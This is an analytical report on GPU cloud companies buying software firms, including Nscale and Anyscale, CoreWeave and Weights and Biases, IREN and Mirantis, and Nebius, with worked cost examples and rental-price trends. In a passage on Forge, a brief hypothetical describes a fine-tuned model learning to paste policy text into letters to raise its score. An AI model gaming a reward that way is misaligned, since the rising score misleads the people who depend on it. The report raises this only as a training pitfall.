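In October, Microsoft cancelled a data-centre project with Nscale in Britain, which put Nscale's planned listing at risk, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. On 10 November, The Telegraph reported that executives were considering postponing the $35 billion listing until 2027. Reuters repeated the story in *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

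Two days later, Nscale filed the updated prospectus with the new debt figure and a warning that it would need more capital. It had previously said its existing resources would last at least 12 months, according to a 4 December report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026). The report, which relies on unnamed sources, puts the listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, though the date could still change.

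Investors had lost some confidence in AI infrastructure by then. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in November, which gave investors a cheaper alternative to Nscale. Nscale also had its own problems, including obstacles to building data centres in Britain and Norway, according to a second Eastmoney report, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026).

Price was another difficulty. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, Eastmoney reports. That is only 10% to 30% more than the March valuation, although Nscale's signed contracts have nearly tripled since the end of 2025. If the range includes Anyscale, subtracting the reported $1.65 billion for it leaves $14.35 billion at the low end, slightly less than Nscale's valuation in March. Investors seem to doubt how much of the contracted value will turn into profit. One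 reason for doubt is that Anthropic can end its contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or get the campus running on time.

### What the delay could mean for Anyscale

Nscale has not said publicly that the Anyscale purchase depends on the listing, so the sale could close first. But the delay matters if Nscale is paying partly in shares. Suppose, as an example, that Anyscale's owners agreed to take half the price, $825 million, in shares that valued Nscale at $30 billion, giving them a 2.75% stake. If Nscale then listed at $17.5 billion, that stake would be worth about $481 million, and the total price would fall from $1.65 billion to about $1.31 billion. The contract might protect the sellers, for instance by giving them more shares if the listing price is low. In that case, Nscale's other shareholders would bear the cost.

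Anyscale's former owners might also wait more than a year after the deal's announcement for their money. Nscale expects nearly all its existing investors to agree not to sell their shares for 180 days after it lists. If that applied to Anyscale's former owners too and Nscale listed in March 2027, they could not sell until late August or September.

Anyscale's employees would be joining a company that is trying to save money. Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the listing is complete, according to Eastmoney. Nscale has promised to take on the whole Anyscale team, so the slowdown shouldn't affect the existing 200 jobs. But Anyscale could find it harder to hire the engineers and support staff it would need if its business kept growing as fast as its founders reported.

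## What happened after CoreWeave bought Weights and Biases?

Nscale's deal is too recent to judge, but CoreWeave has owned Weights and Biases, which makes an experiment tracker, since 5 May 2025. CoreWeave says the Weights and Biases tools still work with any cloud. It has also built new products around the tracker, for which it supplies the computing, and most of them no longer carry the Weights and Biases name. The effect on revenue is hard to see because CoreWeave was already selling nearly all the computing it could offer.

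CoreWeave agreed to buy Weights and Biases in early March 2025, a few weeks before it went public. The Information reported a price of about $1.7 billion, but CoreWeave gave no price when it announced that the purchase was complete. The reported price is close to the one for Anyscale, but CoreWeave was a much larger buyer than Nscale. CoreWeave's reported price was about 90% of its 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion, while the reported price for Anyscale is 50 times Nscale's 2025 revenue.

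### What the tracker does

To use the tracker, a programmer adds a few lines of code to a training program. Each time the program runs, these lines send its settings to Weights and Biases' service, then send measurements such as the model's error rate as training goes on. The programmer can also record which data the run used and which model file it produced. The service lists all the runs on a web page, where the team can sort them and plot them together.

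Suppose the insurer fine-tunes 12 versions of its model, one for each combination of three learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step), two sets of letters and two lengths of training. The best version drafts an acceptable reply to 91% of the test letters. A version that differs only in using uncleaned training letters does so for 84%. The team can see from the tracker that the cleaning probably made the difference. If a customer complains a year later, the team can look up which letters the live model was trained on.

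Tracking produces very little data. A run that records 50 measurements at each of 10,000 steps produces 500,000 numbers, or about 4 megabytes at eight bytes each, while a full checkpoint of the insurer's model is 1,120 gigabytes. The tracker therefore works about equally well wherever the model is trained, as long as the machines can connect to the service.

By the end of 2025, the Weights and Biases name covered more than tracking. In its annual report, CoreWeave lists W&B Models for the first stage of training, W&B Training for later stages, W&B Inference for serving models, and W&B Weave for evaluating and monitoring agents. An agent is a model that works through a series of steps, often using other software. The insurer's agent might look up a policy, check past payments and then draft a reply.

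### Three more purchases in 2025

CoreWeave bought three more software companies that autumn, all within about six months of completing the Weights and Biases deal.

| Company | Bought | What it makes | Place in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and Biases | May 2025 | Experiment tracker and tools for evaluating agents | Experiment tracking and evaluation |
| OpenPipe | September 2025 | Tools for training agents with reinforcement learning | Training |
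| Marimo | October 2025 | An open-source notebook for writing and running Python | Developer tools, used alongside training and tracking |
| Monolith | November 2025 | Simulation and machine learning for industrial companies | Applications |

OpenPipe's tools train agents much as the insurer trained its model to draft replies. For an agent, the scoring program could check whether a claim ended with the correct payment, so nobody has to write out the right action for every step.

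A notebook is a document that mixes code with its results. In an ordinary notebook, a programmer who changes one piece of code has to rerun everything that depends on it, or the charts further down will show old numbers. Marimo's notebook is "reactive", meaning it updates dependent results automatically. If the insurer's analyst raises the pass mark for a good draft from 0.8 to 0.9, the chart of passing drafts changes at once.

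Of the companies CoreWeave bought, Monolith is the furthest from its core business. Monolith's customers are manufacturers and other industrial companies that want to use AI to help design physical products. A hypothetical pump maker could train a model on 300 past laboratory tests, then use it to choose which of 1,000 new designs to build and test. Such a customer might need far fewer GPUs than an AI lab, but more help from engineers.

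CoreWeave's engineers now work alongside the Aston Martin Formula 1 team, helping it use AI to make faster race decisions, according to Stevens (2026) in *Forward-deployed engineers help CoreWeave race the F1 clock*. The article's picture shows Richard Ahlfeld, Monolith's founder, which suggests that he was still involved almost a year after the sale.

None of these four companies makes software for the distributed computing layer, where Ray runs, so CoreWeave doesn't own a company like Anyscale. CoreWeave has its own products for the layer below, a managed Kubernetes service and a version of Slurm on Kubernetes, and customers can run Ray on top of these.

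### Joining the software to the chips

In October 2025, a month after buying OpenPipe, CoreWeave launched the first product to combine OpenPipe's work with that of Weights and Biases, a "serverless" reinforcement-learning service. Serverless means that the customer doesn't reserve or manage any machines. The customer supplies the task and the scoring method, and the provider finds the chips. CoreWeave describes the service as the first of its kind to be publicly available.

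Reinforcement learning is a good candidate for this approach because it leaves chips idle so much of the time. In the insurer's 64-GPU example, a 100-second round took up 6,400 GPU-seconds, but the chips worked for only 2,720 of them. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the insurer would pay $192 an hour, including about $110 for idle time. A provider with many customers can fill the gaps in one job with work from another. If it kept its chips busy 85% of the time, it would need 2,720 ÷ 0.85 = 3,200 GPU-seconds for the insurer's round, half as many as before.

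The real saving could be much smaller. The provider has to load the right model whenever it switches between customers, and the insurer's model takes up 140 gigabytes. Sharing works best when customers train small add-ons to the same open model, because most of that model can then stay in memory. The provider can also keep the saving instead of lowering its price.

A year later, CoreWeave put most of its software for developers under one name, Forge, which it announced at its 2026 Fully Connected conference. Czuprynski (2026) recounts in *CoreWeave Forge* that the company presented its work on agent development to a group of independent technology writers in early October. Forge is meant to connect the tools for running, evaluating and improving agents so that teams can easily repeat the whole cycle, according to Faye (2026) in *CoreWeave Forge speeds up the AI improvement loop*.

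For the insurer, one cycle might go like this:

1. Agent Lens, a monitoring tool, shows that the live agent often misstates the excess on flood claims.
2. The team collects 400 of these claims and writes correct replies to half of them.
3. A serverless service fine-tunes the model on those 200 replies. The team keeps the other 200 claims for testing.
4. The tracker compares the new version with the old one on the test claims. An AI research assistant called ARIA can help analyse the results.
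5. The team saves the better version in a registry, which records the data and model versions, and puts it into service.

Teams could already do each of these steps with separate tools. Forge saves them from moving data between those tools or writing software to connect them. CoreWeave (2026) still labels some of Forge a preview, including Agent Lens and a tool for making smaller copies of a model.

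Forge also includes services for running models, which reinforcement learning requires a lot of. In *AI inference gets a full stack as CoreWeave launches Forge*, Anthony (2026) calls running models the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. This fits the insurer's example, where writing the drafts took 60 of the 100 seconds in each round.

### How useful is Forge?

Much of the published detail about Forge comes from CoreWeave or from coverage of its events. This material describes what the tools are for but is weak evidence of how well they work.

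The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026) is one of the more independent assessments. Its author had earlier called GPU clouds "one-trick ponies" with no lasting advantage once Nvidia's chips stop being scarce. After seeing CoreWeave's presentation, the author wrote that the company had offered an approach to two real problems. The event's organiser paid for meals and part of the travel but had no control over the article.

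The first problem is the repeated work around fine-tuning, which includes preparing data, testing the model and working out what went wrong. In some of the author's experiments, the test scores improved while the model got worse. A connected set of tools can help a team notice this sooner, but the team still has to choose the right test. If the insurer's scoring program rewards every correct policy term, the model may learn to paste pages of policy text into its letters, and the tracker would show a rising score even though no customer would want to read them.

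The second problem is the cost of serving a customised model. The CTO Advisor found that managed services often make customers reserve dedicated capacity for such models, but charge for standard models by the token (a word or part of a word).

The difference can be large for a small user. Suppose the insurer handles 2,000 letters a day, each using 1,500 tokens, or about 1.1 billion tokens a year. At a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, it would pay about $1,100 a year. Four reserved GPUs at $3 an hour each would cost $105,120, almost 100 times as much. The gap narrows as traffic grows, and a very busy service might be cheaper on its own chips.

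CoreWeave sells both arrangements. Its serverless service runs open models and charges by the token, while its dedicated service runs a customer's own model on GPUs the customer selects. The insurer would need to check whether its fine-tuned model qualifies for the cheaper option.

### Has the purchase paid off?

CoreWeave's revenue has grown sharply since it bought Weights and Biases, but probably for other reasons. It reported $2.58 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $3.66 billion for the third. In August, chief executive Michael Intrator said near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). A company in that position can sell more only by switching on more chips. Good software might help it get better prices or keep customers longer, but these benefits would appear mainly when contracts come up for renewal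 or chips become easier to find.

Software sales would also have to be very large to stand out in CoreWeave's results. The company's revenue was about $40 million a day in the third quarter. A hypothetical $100 million a year in software sales would equal two and a half days of that revenue, or less than 1% of the $13 billion to $13.3 billion that CoreWeave expects for 2026, according to Wheatley.

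It is hard to tell from CoreWeave's accounts how much Weights and Biases contributes to revenue. CoreWeave divides its revenue between committed contracts and on-demand use, and a software customer could belong to either group. When one contract covers several services, CoreWeave may split the payment according to what each would cost on its own. A large customer's bill can therefore include software that the customer might not have bought separately.

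CoreWeave's research and development costs rose from $56 million in 2024 to $352 million in 2025, or from about 3% of revenue to 7%. Its purchases of the four companies probably account for part of the increase, since it took on their engineers. Employee share awards probably account for another part, since CoreWeave began to count some of them as a cost only when it listed its shares.

CoreWeave would also have to record a loss if it no longer expected to recover the value of the software and customer relationships it had bought. It made no material write-downs of this kind in 2025. By the end of that year, though, it had owned Weights and Biases for less than eight months and the other three companies for less than four, so a write-down would have been surprising.

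CoreWeave reported good overall results for the third quarter of 2026 and raised its forecast for the year's adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, to between $1.275 billion and $1.375 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026) quotes Intrator on the quarter's growth, its profit margin and the roughly $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits that CoreWeave expected over the next three months. These achievements came mostly from the chip-rental business.

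CoreWeave also won new customers, such as Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, which signed a multi-year contract in November. 24/7 Wall St. describes it as a deal for cloud infrastructure with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Wayve will use the chips to train, evaluate and simulate its driving models. CoreWeave's software could help with that work, but the description doesn't suggest that Wayve chose CoreWeave for its software.

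Another purchase of this size would now be harder. CoreWeave's shares had lost more than 40% of their value in the month before the results, and some of its bonds yielded more than 16%. At that rate, borrowing $1.7 billion would cost $272 million a year. CoreWeave can borrow for data centres against signed take-or-pay contracts, but a software company's customers usually commit to much less. Paying in shares would also be expensive, because at the market value of $22.4 billion that 24/7 Wall St. gives, CoreWeave would have to give the sellers about 7% of the enlarged company.

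### Has CoreWeave stayed neutral?

When it completed the purchase, CoreWeave promised that Weights and Biases customers could keep choosing "any infrastructure provider", along with any model, framework or way of installing the software. In autumn 2026, CoreWeave still advertised Forge as open to a customer's own model, framework or cloud. It also has separate price lists and logins for Forge and its infrastructure, which suggests that customers can buy the software without renting a cluster. This evidence all comes from CoreWeave, but the company has at least not dropped the promise.

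The promise means more for some products than for others:

| Forge product | What it does | Who chooses the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases Models | Tracks and compares training runs | The customer |
| Serverless fine-tuning | Trains open models on the customer's examples | CoreWeave |
| Serverless reinforcement learning | Trains models from scores | CoreWeave |
| Serverless inference | Runs open models and charges by the token | CoreWeave |
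| Dedicated inference | Runs the customer's own model | The customer picks the type of GPU, and CoreWeave manages it |

The insurer can still train its model on Amazon's machines and send the measurements to the tracker. But if it uses the serverless services, it buys the computing from CoreWeave as part of the product. These services haven't taken anything away from customers of other clouds, but as more new features include computing, more of the product will bring business to CoreWeave's data centres.

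The tracker may also be more useful on CoreWeave's cloud, where customers can combine it with data from the machines. CoreWeave's monitoring software can also identify a GPU that is slowing down the rest. Finding that GPU can save a lot of money. If one of the insurer's 64 GPUs runs at two-thirds of its normal speed, it holds back all the others, and the insurer loses about as much work as 21 GPUs could do. On Amazon's machines, the tracker would still show that training had slowed down, but the insurer might need Amazon's tools to find the faulty chip.

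Part of this advantage is unavoidable, because CoreWeave has detailed information about its own machines and can't get the same information from Amazon. But it could let other clouds send their machine data to the tracker in the same format. Whether it does so would be a better test of neutrality than whether the basic tracker still runs elsewhere.

Weights and Biases customers that rent chips from other clouds might also worry about what CoreWeave can learn from them. When the deal closed, CoreWeave said it would gain "actionable insight into AI's highest-impact uses across the industry". Training records can show how many GPUs a company uses and how quickly its needs are growing, which would be useful to a GPU cloud's salespeople. CoreWeave may have meant only general knowledge of the market, but these customers still have reason to check who can see their records and for what purpose.

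CoreWeave has moved away from the Weights and Biases brand faster than from its promise of openness. Its annual report for 2025 gave four products the W&B name, but in its list of Forge products only the tracker has it. Others, such as serverless reinforcement learning and notebooks, have descriptive names. Faye (2026), in *CoreWeave makes the case for an open, full-stack AI cloud*, describes a strategy of combining CoreWeave's tools with those of partners, which also puts CoreWeave's own platform at the centre. Anyscale's customers might expect something similar, since Nscale promised to keep the Anyscale brand but didn't say for how long.

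Staying neutral between clouds also takes less work for a tracker than for Anyscale's service. The tracker only has to receive a few megabytes of measurements from each run. Anyscale has to start machines, replace broken ones and add more when demand rises, and its engineers must keep that working as Amazon, Microsoft and Google change their systems. Nscale could continue to support all three clouds but put less work into them than into its own. CoreWeave's record is therefore only modest evidence that Anyscale will keep working equally well on every cloud.

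## What have other GPU clouds bought, built or borrowed?

Other GPU clouds have made smaller purchases than CoreWeave and Nscale have, mostly of companies that make software for managing clusters or serving models. IREN bought Mirantis, which makes cluster-management software, for about $625 million. Nebius announced three purchases in 2026, the largest for about $643 million. Many other clouds build their own software, license it or leave customers to provide it. Lightning AI, a software company, merged with a GPU cloud.

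### IREN's purchase of Mirantis

IREN announced on 5 May 2026 that it would buy Mirantis. It agreed to pay in its own shares, worth about $625 million at signing, according to StorageNewsletter's *IREN Announces Acquisition of Mirantis to Strengthen AI Cloud Delivery Capabilities* (2026). IREN (2026) announced on 4 August that it had completed the purchase. It issued about 12.6 million shares and also gave about $40 million in cash, restricted stock units (shares that employees receive over time) and other payments.

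IREN had fixed the number of shares at signing, so their value could change before the deal closed. If the shares made up the whole $625 million, each was worth about $50 at signing. Every $10 change in the share price after that changed the value of the payment by $126 million.

Mirantis is a different kind of company from Anyscale. SiliconANGLE reports that it began by selling support and products for OpenStack, an open-source system for managing data centres, and raised about $220 million from investors including Intel and Goldman Sachs. It has more than 1,500 business customers and, according to MarketBeat (2026), 650 employees. IREN therefore paid slightly less than $1 million per employee, compared with about $8 million in the Anyscale deal.

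ChainCatcher's *IREN acquires Mirantis for $625 million in an all-stock deal* repeats The Block's estimate that the price was four to five times Mirantis's revenue. That would mean annual revenue of $125 million to $156 million. A fairly low multiple makes sense for a company that sells a lot of technical support, since it must hire more people as that business grows.

### What k0rdent does

Mirantis's main product is k0rdent, an open-source platform for managing many Kubernetes clusters from one place. IREN's *From Electrons to AI* (2026) describes k0rdent AI, a version for companies that run AI infrastructure for others. If the insurer rented its 64 GPUs from IREN, k0rdent AI could prepare them as follows:

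1. It finds the eight new servers on the network through the small management computer built into each one, then installs an operating system and GPU drivers.
2. It gives the insurer its own network and storage, and keeps them separate from those of other customers.
3. It creates a Kubernetes cluster on the servers, with Slurm on top if the insurer wants it.
4. It monitors the GPUs and network, and repairs some faults automatically.
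5. It measures what the insurer uses and produces the bill.

An administrator can save a cluster's configuration as a template. If 40 IREN customers want the same setup, IREN can create all 40 clusters from one template, which is faster and less error-prone than configuring each by hand.

The platform can also split one GPU into several virtual ones. It can divide an H100 into as many as seven, each with about 10 gigabytes of memory. A small model that sorts the insurer's letters by type might need only one, so IREN could rent the other six to someone else.

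Most of this work is in provisioning and orchestration, the layer below Anyscale's. Once k0rdent has created the cluster, Ray can spread the insurer's training job across it.

The boundary isn't strict, because k0rdent AI also offers training and serving as managed services. It can set up clusters with MLflow, an open-source experiment tracker similar to Weights and Biases' tracker. IREN can therefore offer customers a tracker without having bought a company that makes one. But MLflow by itself gives IREN no advantage, because every other cloud can also use it for free.

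IREN said it would run Mirantis as a separate subsidiary that keeps serving its existing customers. Mirantis's technology chief wrote that k0rdent would remain open source and that the maintainers of the company's open-source projects would stay.

### Mirantis's effect so far

IREN's revenue from AI computing rose from $71 million in the June quarter to $200 million in the September quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*. The main cause was a new data centre in Texas that IREN delivered to Microsoft. IREN owned Mirantis for less than two months of the quarter. If the revenue estimate above is right, Mirantis's existing business brought in about $20 million to $24 million in that time, which could explain only a small part of the increase.

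IREN says Mirantis has already helped it win several contracts, but doesn't name them. In July, IREN signed $2.8 billion of contracts that covered both bare-metal servers and managed services, according to Telecompaper's *Iren signs USD 2.8 bn in AI cloud contracts*. That fits IREN's account, although the total doesn't show how much customers will pay for the managed services. In its August results, IREN (2026) described Mirantis's managed services as a source of revenue beyond its 2026 computing capacity, which was already largely sold out.

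### Nebius and the cost of serving models

Nebius has concentrated on a higher layer of the software stack. Its Token Factory is a managed service that runs more than a dozen open models, so customers don't have to manage GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nebius acquires AI model optimization startup Eigen AI for $643M* (2026). On 1 May, Nebius agreed to buy Eigen AI, which makes models run faster and more cheaply, for about $643 million in cash and shares (Nebius, 2026). It completed the purchase on 10 June (Nebius, 2026).

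One of Eigen's founders, Wei-Chen Wang, worked on AWQ, a widely used method of quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. The insurer's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 35 at four bits, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte H100 with room left for users' requests. Rounding the parameters so heavily can make the answers worse, so AWQ identifies the parameters that matter most to the output and limits their rounding errors.

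If the insurer had been serving its model on four GPUs, it could now use one. But its cost per letter would probably fall by less than three-quarters, because one GPU can't handle as many requests as four.

AWQ is public, so Nebius didn't need to buy Eigen to use it. It paid mainly for Eigen's other software and for researchers who might develop more methods like it. The two companies had worked together before the deal, and Nebius says their versions of some open models ranked among the fastest on Artificial Analysis, an independent testing site. Those rankings are some evidence of Eigen's skill, but the earlier collaboration also shows that Nebius could get Eigen's help without owning it.

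In October, Nebius bought Inferize, which had 17 employees and had built technology to reduce unused GPU capacity when demand changes, according to Orbach (2026) in *Nebius acquires 10-month-old stealth AI startup Inferize in $100-150 million deal*. Suppose the insurer needs 12 GPUs for ten hours of the day and four for the other 14. Keeping 12 running all day uses 288 GPU-hours, but the work needs only 176, so 112 (39%) are wasted unless something else can use the chips. The reported price is $5.9 million to $8.8 million per employee. Inferize had not yet launched publicly, so Nebius was probably paying more for the team and its technology than for an existing business.

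In February, Nebius (2026) agreed to buy Tavily, which provides web search for AI agents, for an undisclosed price. The insurer's agent might use Tavily to check whether there was a storm on the date given in a claim. Nebius said that Tavily would keep its brand and existing customers, much as Nscale later promised for Anyscale. Tavily reported more than three million monthly downloads of its developer software.

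Prime Intellect, a smaller GPU cloud valued at $1 billion in July 2026, also bought a startup to run models faster. In *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, Palazzolo describes a crowded market where such providers are looking for ways to stand out. The article's tags suggest the startup was Moondream.

### Lightning AI gets its own chips

Lightning AI makes PyTorch Lightning, an open-source framework that simplifies writing PyTorch training programs, and runs a platform for building and serving models. In January 2026 it merged with Voltage Park, a GPU cloud. The combined company uses the Lightning AI name, has Lightning's founder as chief executive and was valued at more than $2.5 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Voltage Park.

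The merger gave Lightning more than 36,000 GPUs of its own. Voltage Park promised that Lightning's customers could keep using Amazon and other clouds and send work to Lightning's GPUs when they needed more capacity. Voltage Park's customers got optional software for serving models and managing teams at no extra charge.

The company reported annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $500 million. Most of this could easily come from renting out GPUs, since 36,000 of them rented around the clock at $1.60 an hour would bring in about $505 million a year. Giving software away makes sense for a company with so many GPUs to rent out, but it puts pressure on companies that sell only software.

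Voltage Park bought TensorDock, a marketplace for renting GPUs, in March 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics' *GPUaaS provider Voltage Park acquires GPU cloud marketplace TensorDock*. The deal gave Voltage Park a wider range of machines to offer and another way to reach customers.

### The deals compared

The table lists these deals alongside the largest ones by CoreWeave and Nscale. Each deal is dated by its announcement, except the Lightning AI merger, which is dated by its completion.

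| Buyer | Target | Date | Price and payment | Layer of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Weights and Biases | March 2025 | Reported $1.7 billion | Experiment tracking and evaluation |
| Voltage Park | TensorDock | March 2025 | Not disclosed | GPU marketplace, outside the software stack |
| Lightning AI | Voltage Park (merger) | January 2026 | Combined company valued at over $2.5 billion | Chips and data centres |
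| Nebius | Tavily | February 2026 | Not disclosed | Tools for agents, just below applications |
| Nebius | Eigen AI | May 2026 | About $643 million in cash and shares | Training and serving |
| IREN | Mirantis | May 2026 | About $625 million at signing, mostly in shares | Provisioning and orchestration |
| Nscale | Anyscale | July 2026 | Reported $1.65 billion, split between cash and shares unclear | Distributed computing |
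| Nebius | Inferize | October 2026 | Reported $100 million to $150 million | Serving |
| Prime Intellect | Probably Moondream | October 2026 | Unclear | Serving |

The four largest software acquisitions were each in a different layer, so GPU clouds don't seem to agree on which layer is most worth owning. Serving attracted the most deals. Nebius cites a forecast that running models will account for about two-thirds of demand for AI computing in 2026, which would make even small savings in serving valuable.

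CoreWeave and Nscale account for about 70% of the roughly $4.7 billion in known and reported prices, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical GPU cloud would spend. Most GPU clouds may not be buying software companies. SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 providers in late 2025, and the table includes only six GPU clouds as buyers.

Nebius took about six weeks to complete the Eigen deal, and IREN took three months to complete the Mirantis deal. By 5 December, Anyscale's sale had been pending for more than four months. That is still within the period Nscale gave, so the wait alone isn't a sign of trouble.

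### Renting out bare machines

A GPU cloud can also leave nearly all the software to its customers. IREN's results show that this can be very profitable while chips are scarce. IREN estimated in August that its recent three-year contracts would pay back the cost of the GPUs and related equipment in about two years. In the September quarter its AI business had a gross margin of 86%, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese report. A new contract for H100s, by then an older chip, was priced at twice the level of an earlier one.

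IREN's margin leaves out depreciation (the loss in value of chips and buildings as they age), and its payback estimate leaves out the data centre, both of which are large costs. IREN as a whole lost $263 million in the quarter. Even so, customers were paying high prices for chips before Mirantis could have made much difference.

Large customers may prefer bare-metal servers. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-chief executive, cites hyperscalers as an example of customers that want bare metal, and ordinary businesses as an example of those that want a managed service. Microsoft accounts for almost half of IREN's $20 billion in contracted value. A cloud that serves only bare-metal customers can save on software and support, but it depends on a few buyers who know what chips should cost. It also has little to offer a customer such as an insurer, whose engineers would have to set up Kubernetes, storage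 and monitoring themselves.

### Building and licensing

A cloud that builds its own software can design it around its own machines. Nebius had already built Token Factory before it bought Eigen, and CoreWeave developed its own service for running Slurm on Kubernetes. IREN is hiring as well as buying, and in July it appointed Kambiz Aghili, a former product executive at Oracle's cloud business, to lead product strategy for its bare-metal and managed services (IREN, 2026). Clouds often combine building and buying, because an in-house team can also adapt the software the company buys.

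GPU clouds can pay for other companies' software and expertise instead of building their own. Mirantis designed k0rdent AI for service providers, and IREN has promised to keep developing it for Mirantis's customers. Independent suppliers can still attract money, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *GPU infrastructure management startup Hydra Host raises $100M*.

GPU clouds can also get help with the physical installation. GDT, a Texas company that assembles computer systems, has sold AI infrastructure and related services to about 20 GPU clouds, according to *Before Sale to Softcat, GDT Tapped Into Nvidia-Fueled Neocloud Gold Rush* (Martin, 2026). *Neoclouds collaborate to transform AI infrastructure* (Hof, 2026) covers an August discussion about neoclouds between the GPU cloud Crusoe, the server maker Supermicro, the storage-software company Vast Data and the memory maker Kioxia.

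When a GPU cloud licenses software, its rivals can license the same product, and one of them can buy the supplier. A cloud that chose Mirantis's k0rdent in 2025 now depends on software from a subsidiary of IREN, a direct competitor. Because k0rdent is open source, that cloud could stop paying Mirantis and keep using the code, but it would have to find support elsewhere.

### What each route costs

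The cheapest option depends heavily on the cloud's size. At hypothetical prices, a cloud could license cluster-management software for five cents per GPU-hour, or hire 50 engineers at $300,000 a year each to build and maintain its own. The licence would cost $438 per GPU per year, while the engineers would cost $15 million a year regardless of the number of GPUs.

| Size of cloud | Licence, per year | In-house team, per year |
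|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPUs | $0.4 million | $15 million |
| 10,000 GPUs | $4.4 million | $15 million |
| 150,000 GPUs | $65.7 million | $15 million |

Licensing and building cost the same at about 34,000 GPUs. Below that size, a cloud should license unless it needs something that no supplier sells. Above it, building looks cheaper, but the cloud has to wait for the software and might end up with a worse product.

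Buying a company costs much more at the start. If IREN's shareholders expect a 10% annual return, the $625 million spent on Mirantis needs to earn $62.5 million a year. MarketBeat reports that in May, IREN was aiming for 150,000 GPUs in 2026. With that many GPUs, avoiding the hypothetical licence fee would save slightly more than $62.5 million. But IREN also has to pay Mirantis's staff, and an in-house team would have avoided the same fee for $15 million.

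The purchase therefore makes more sense if IREN also values what it couldn't build quickly, especially Mirantis's support team and 1,500 customers. Mirantis's existing revenue should cover at least part of its staff costs. To justify the rest of the price, IREN might need to sell more computing to those customers or charge more for managed services. For example, an extra 25 cents per GPU-hour on 30,000 GPUs would bring in about $66 million a year.

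A software company that gets its own chips takes on the risk that they will lose value while sitting idle. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, Lightning's 36,000 GPUs would cost $1.08 billion to replace. If they lost their value evenly over five years, Lightning would lose $216 million a year. A software company that rents chips only when its customers need them can avoid most of that cost, but it has to pay another cloud's prices and may not find enough chips when demand is high.

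## Why would a company that rents out chips buy software?

Software could help a GPU cloud avoid competing on price, earn higher margins, win smaller customers and keep its chips busier. Buying a software company also brings in engineers who are hard to hire, and gives investors a reason to value the buyer more highly. For Nscale, the best reasons are probably the engineers and the chance to design software and machines together. Avoiding price competition and keeping chips busier are weak reasons while chips are scarce, and Nscale's two largest customers have little need for Anyscale's service.

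### The case the two companies make

Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, contrasts the company with providers that "just buy GPUs and rent them". He says that with Anyscale, customers can process data, train models, serve them and deploy agents "all in one place". Nscale expects this to widen its customer base, for example in healthcare, e-commerce and robotics.

Anyscale's chief executive, Keerti Melkote, argues that companies are moving from using AI to building their own, and that to do this well they need software and infrastructure "designed together". Melkote calls the combined company "the first full-stack AI hyperscaler" and says it will run AI jobs at greater scale and lower cost.

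Payne's claim depends on whether customers would rather buy everything from one supplier, while Melkote's depends on whether Anyscale's software runs better on Nscale's machines than on anyone else's. A customer could value having a single supplier even if the software ran no faster, or get the faster software and still want a second supplier.

Nscale already sold managed versions of Kubernetes and Slurm, and a tool that helps developers write better prompts, according to SiliconANGLE. Anyscale adds the distributed computing layer above Kubernetes and Slurm, and about 200 people who know that layer well.

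The day after the announcement, Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, argued in *Nscale Acquires Anyscale* (2026) that the deal's value lies in talent and joint design. He wrote that the deal alone gives Nscale no lasting protection from rivals, because anyone can run Ray elsewhere. He is more sceptical than either chief executive, though Futurum discloses that it does or has done work for companies named in the article.

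### Are chips becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, so they choose mainly on price. An H100 in Norway does the same arithmetic as an H100 in Texas. If a cloud offers only chips, its rivals can undercut it until the rental price is close to the cost of running the chip. Patience thinks GPU clouds are buying software partly to avoid this competition.

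The H100's early history supports the worry. In 2023 it rented for about $4.70 an hour at first, then more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. At $4.70, an owner could recover the cost of the chip in less than a year and a half, which attracted heavy investment. Prices then fell towards $2 as the new chips arrived. They were still falling in 2025, when TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that small providers were cutting their rates while the hyperscalers mostly kept theirs.

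GPU rental prices rose in 2026, though some people had expected them to collapse. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* gave the example of an H100 rental that cost 88% less in September 2025 than in January 2024.

| Period | Chip | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $4.70 at first, later more than $8 |
| Early 2025 | H100 | About $3.20 |
| Later in 2025 | H100 | About $2.80 |
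| Early 2026 | Blackwell | $2.75 |
| Two months later | Blackwell | $4.08 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 in transactions, $3.53 advertised |

The figures come from different samples, so they show only the rough direction. The two October prices for the same chip, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), differ by 29%. One is an index of actual rentals from GPU clouds, and the other is the median of 36 advertised rates.

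Still, the evidence of a shortage is strong. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* found that prices for one-year H100 rentals rose 40%, and attributed the shortage to demand for Anthropic's models, open models and newly funded AI labs. The Blackwell prices in the table come from the investor Tunguz (2026), who also reported that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

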